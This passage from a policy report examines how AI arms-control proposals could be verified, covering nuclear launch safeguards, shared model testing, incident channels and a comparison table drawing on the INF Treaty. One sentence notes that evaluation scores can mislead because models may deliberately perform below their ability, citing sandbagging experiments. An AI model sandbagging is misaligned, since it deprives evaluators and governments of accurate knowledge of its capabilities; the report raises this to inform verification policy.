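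It is also unclear where a human decision begins. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how they process and present this information. A president might give the order personally after reading a model's mistaken summary of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A safeguard might require officers to confirm a warning from two sources that do not share a model. A government could describe that rule to a rival, but the rival would have to trust the government's claim that officers followed it.

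Governments might obey the ban without inspections because they have their own reasons to fear an accidental launch. However, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would give a government a reason to keep the option. A state that wanted to frighten its enemies with an automatic launch system would have to tell them about it, so that kind of violation might become known without inspections. But the Soviet Union kept its semi-automatic launch system, Perimeter, secret throughout the Cold War.

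A ban based on purpose can work without inspections when the weapon has little military value. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but doesn't limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success, but armies had little need for blinding lasers. A ban on using AI to choose targets would be harder to sustain, since American forces already use Maven to propose targets.

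### Sharing information without limits

Governments that cannot agree on limits can still tell each other more about what they are doing. Arms controllers call such steps confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish these measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, from arms control, which relies on limits or reductions. They think it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology.

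Hickey's "Digital Treaty on Open Skies" is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. Under the digital version, states would test one another's models with fixed sets of problems and with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Hickey suggests starting among allies, and having the United States and China first share results on less sensitive subjects.

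This would add little for models that anyone can already test. It would tell governments more about unreleased and military models, but these are the ones they least want to share. Hickey gives the example of a test showing that a model can track a rival's mobile nuclear launchers. The owner would want to hide that result, which the rival would badly want to know. Test scores can also mislead, because a model may have seen the questions during training or may perform below its ability, as experiments on sandbagging found.

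Rules on how machines behave in public are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It might set a minimum distance between an uncrewed ship and other vessels, or specify how the ship must signal before using force. The crew of another vessel could see whether the ship complied, whatever software it used. If an update changed the ship's behaviour the next day, the next crew to encounter it would see the change.

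The United States and China could use the channel for AI incidents that they agreed to in September 2026 to explain what went wrong. If a software fault caused an autonomous ship to stray into another country's waters, a quick message might keep the other side from treating it as an attack. The message could be a lie, so the channel would work best for faults that the other side could partly confirm.

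Officers could also explain to one another how they test models and who may overrule them. This may be useful if, as Perry World House argues, the military effects of AI depend more on organisations than on any one model. It adds that some testing standards are already public because much of the technology comes from companies, so an agreement could refer to them. Such an exchange would help an army understand its rival's stated procedures, but would not show whether the rival followed them in a war.

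### Would states accept any of this?

Lamberth and Scharre accept the common objection that states will never give up a general-purpose technology, but only as it applies to a complete ban, which they compare to nineteenth-century governments agreeing not to industrialise. Those governments did agree to limit some products of industry, including submarines, aircraft and poison gas, with mixed results. The rule on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

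AI rules that limit a visible object, whatever its use, would encourage governments to get the same result with a different one. An army could replace a banned drone with a permitted missile, or a banned training run with a better algorithm. The INF Treaty had this problem too, since the Soviet Union could still aim its intercontinental missiles at Europe, but the American and Soviet governments thought removing the shorter-range missiles was worthwhile anyway.

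States have accepted some limits without formal inspections, including the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which weakens the objection that they will reject limits they cannot check. Lamberth and Scharre think states keep such promises mainly because they fear that others will retaliate in kind. They cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But a government can retaliate only if it notices the violation, and while it would notice the bombing of its cities, it may never learn that an officer sent a forbidden request to a data centre.

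Perry World House is more hopeful. It considers the obstacles real but often overstated, partly because armed forces take years to absorb new technology, which would give an agreement time to work. One reason to doubt that adoption will be so slow is that Claude went from its first use by American agencies to wartime targeting in about two years.

The table compares the proposals on the four questions of location, number, identity and use. Its ratings are judgements from the evidence above.

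| Rule | Where? | How many? | What is it? | What is it for? | Civilian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on small armed drones** | Hard to check, because drones are easy to hide | Hard to check | Easy to check once found | No need to know | Low |
| **Checkpoint on a weapon** | Only for weapons shown to inspectors | Only for weapons shown to inspectors | Yes, until the next update | Shows which controls can fire, not who chose the target | Low |
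| **Separate military data centres** | Yes, for large sites | Roughly, by counting chips | Partly, from customer records | No need to know if all military customers must move | High |
| **Limits on training and chips** | Yes, for large sites | Yes, with inspectors | Yes, with continuous monitoring | No need to know, apart from the exceptions | Very high |
| **Ban on AI nuclear launch** | Hardly | Does not matter | Hardly | Only the owner knows | None |
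| **Shared tests and notices** | Only what the owner reports | Only what the owner reports | Abilities of the models shared | Only what the owner reports | Very low |

The limits on training and chips draw most on the INF Treaty. They define a forbidden class by a number, as the treaty did with missile range, and they use a register of sites, notices of transfers and counts by inspectors. They help least in telling military from civilian AI, because they treat both alike.

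The requirement for separate data centres is based on the INF Treaty's rule that a treaty-limited item outside its declared sites is a violation. That rule was easier to enforce for missiles, because an inspector could recognise an SS-20 anywhere but may not recognise an army's account at a civilian host. The treaty banned missiles whatever warhead they carried, and the drone ban takes the same approach, but drones lack the known bases that made the missiles easier to find. The nuclear launch ban has almost nothing in common with the INF method, because it covers a decision, which leaves inspectors with no object to count.
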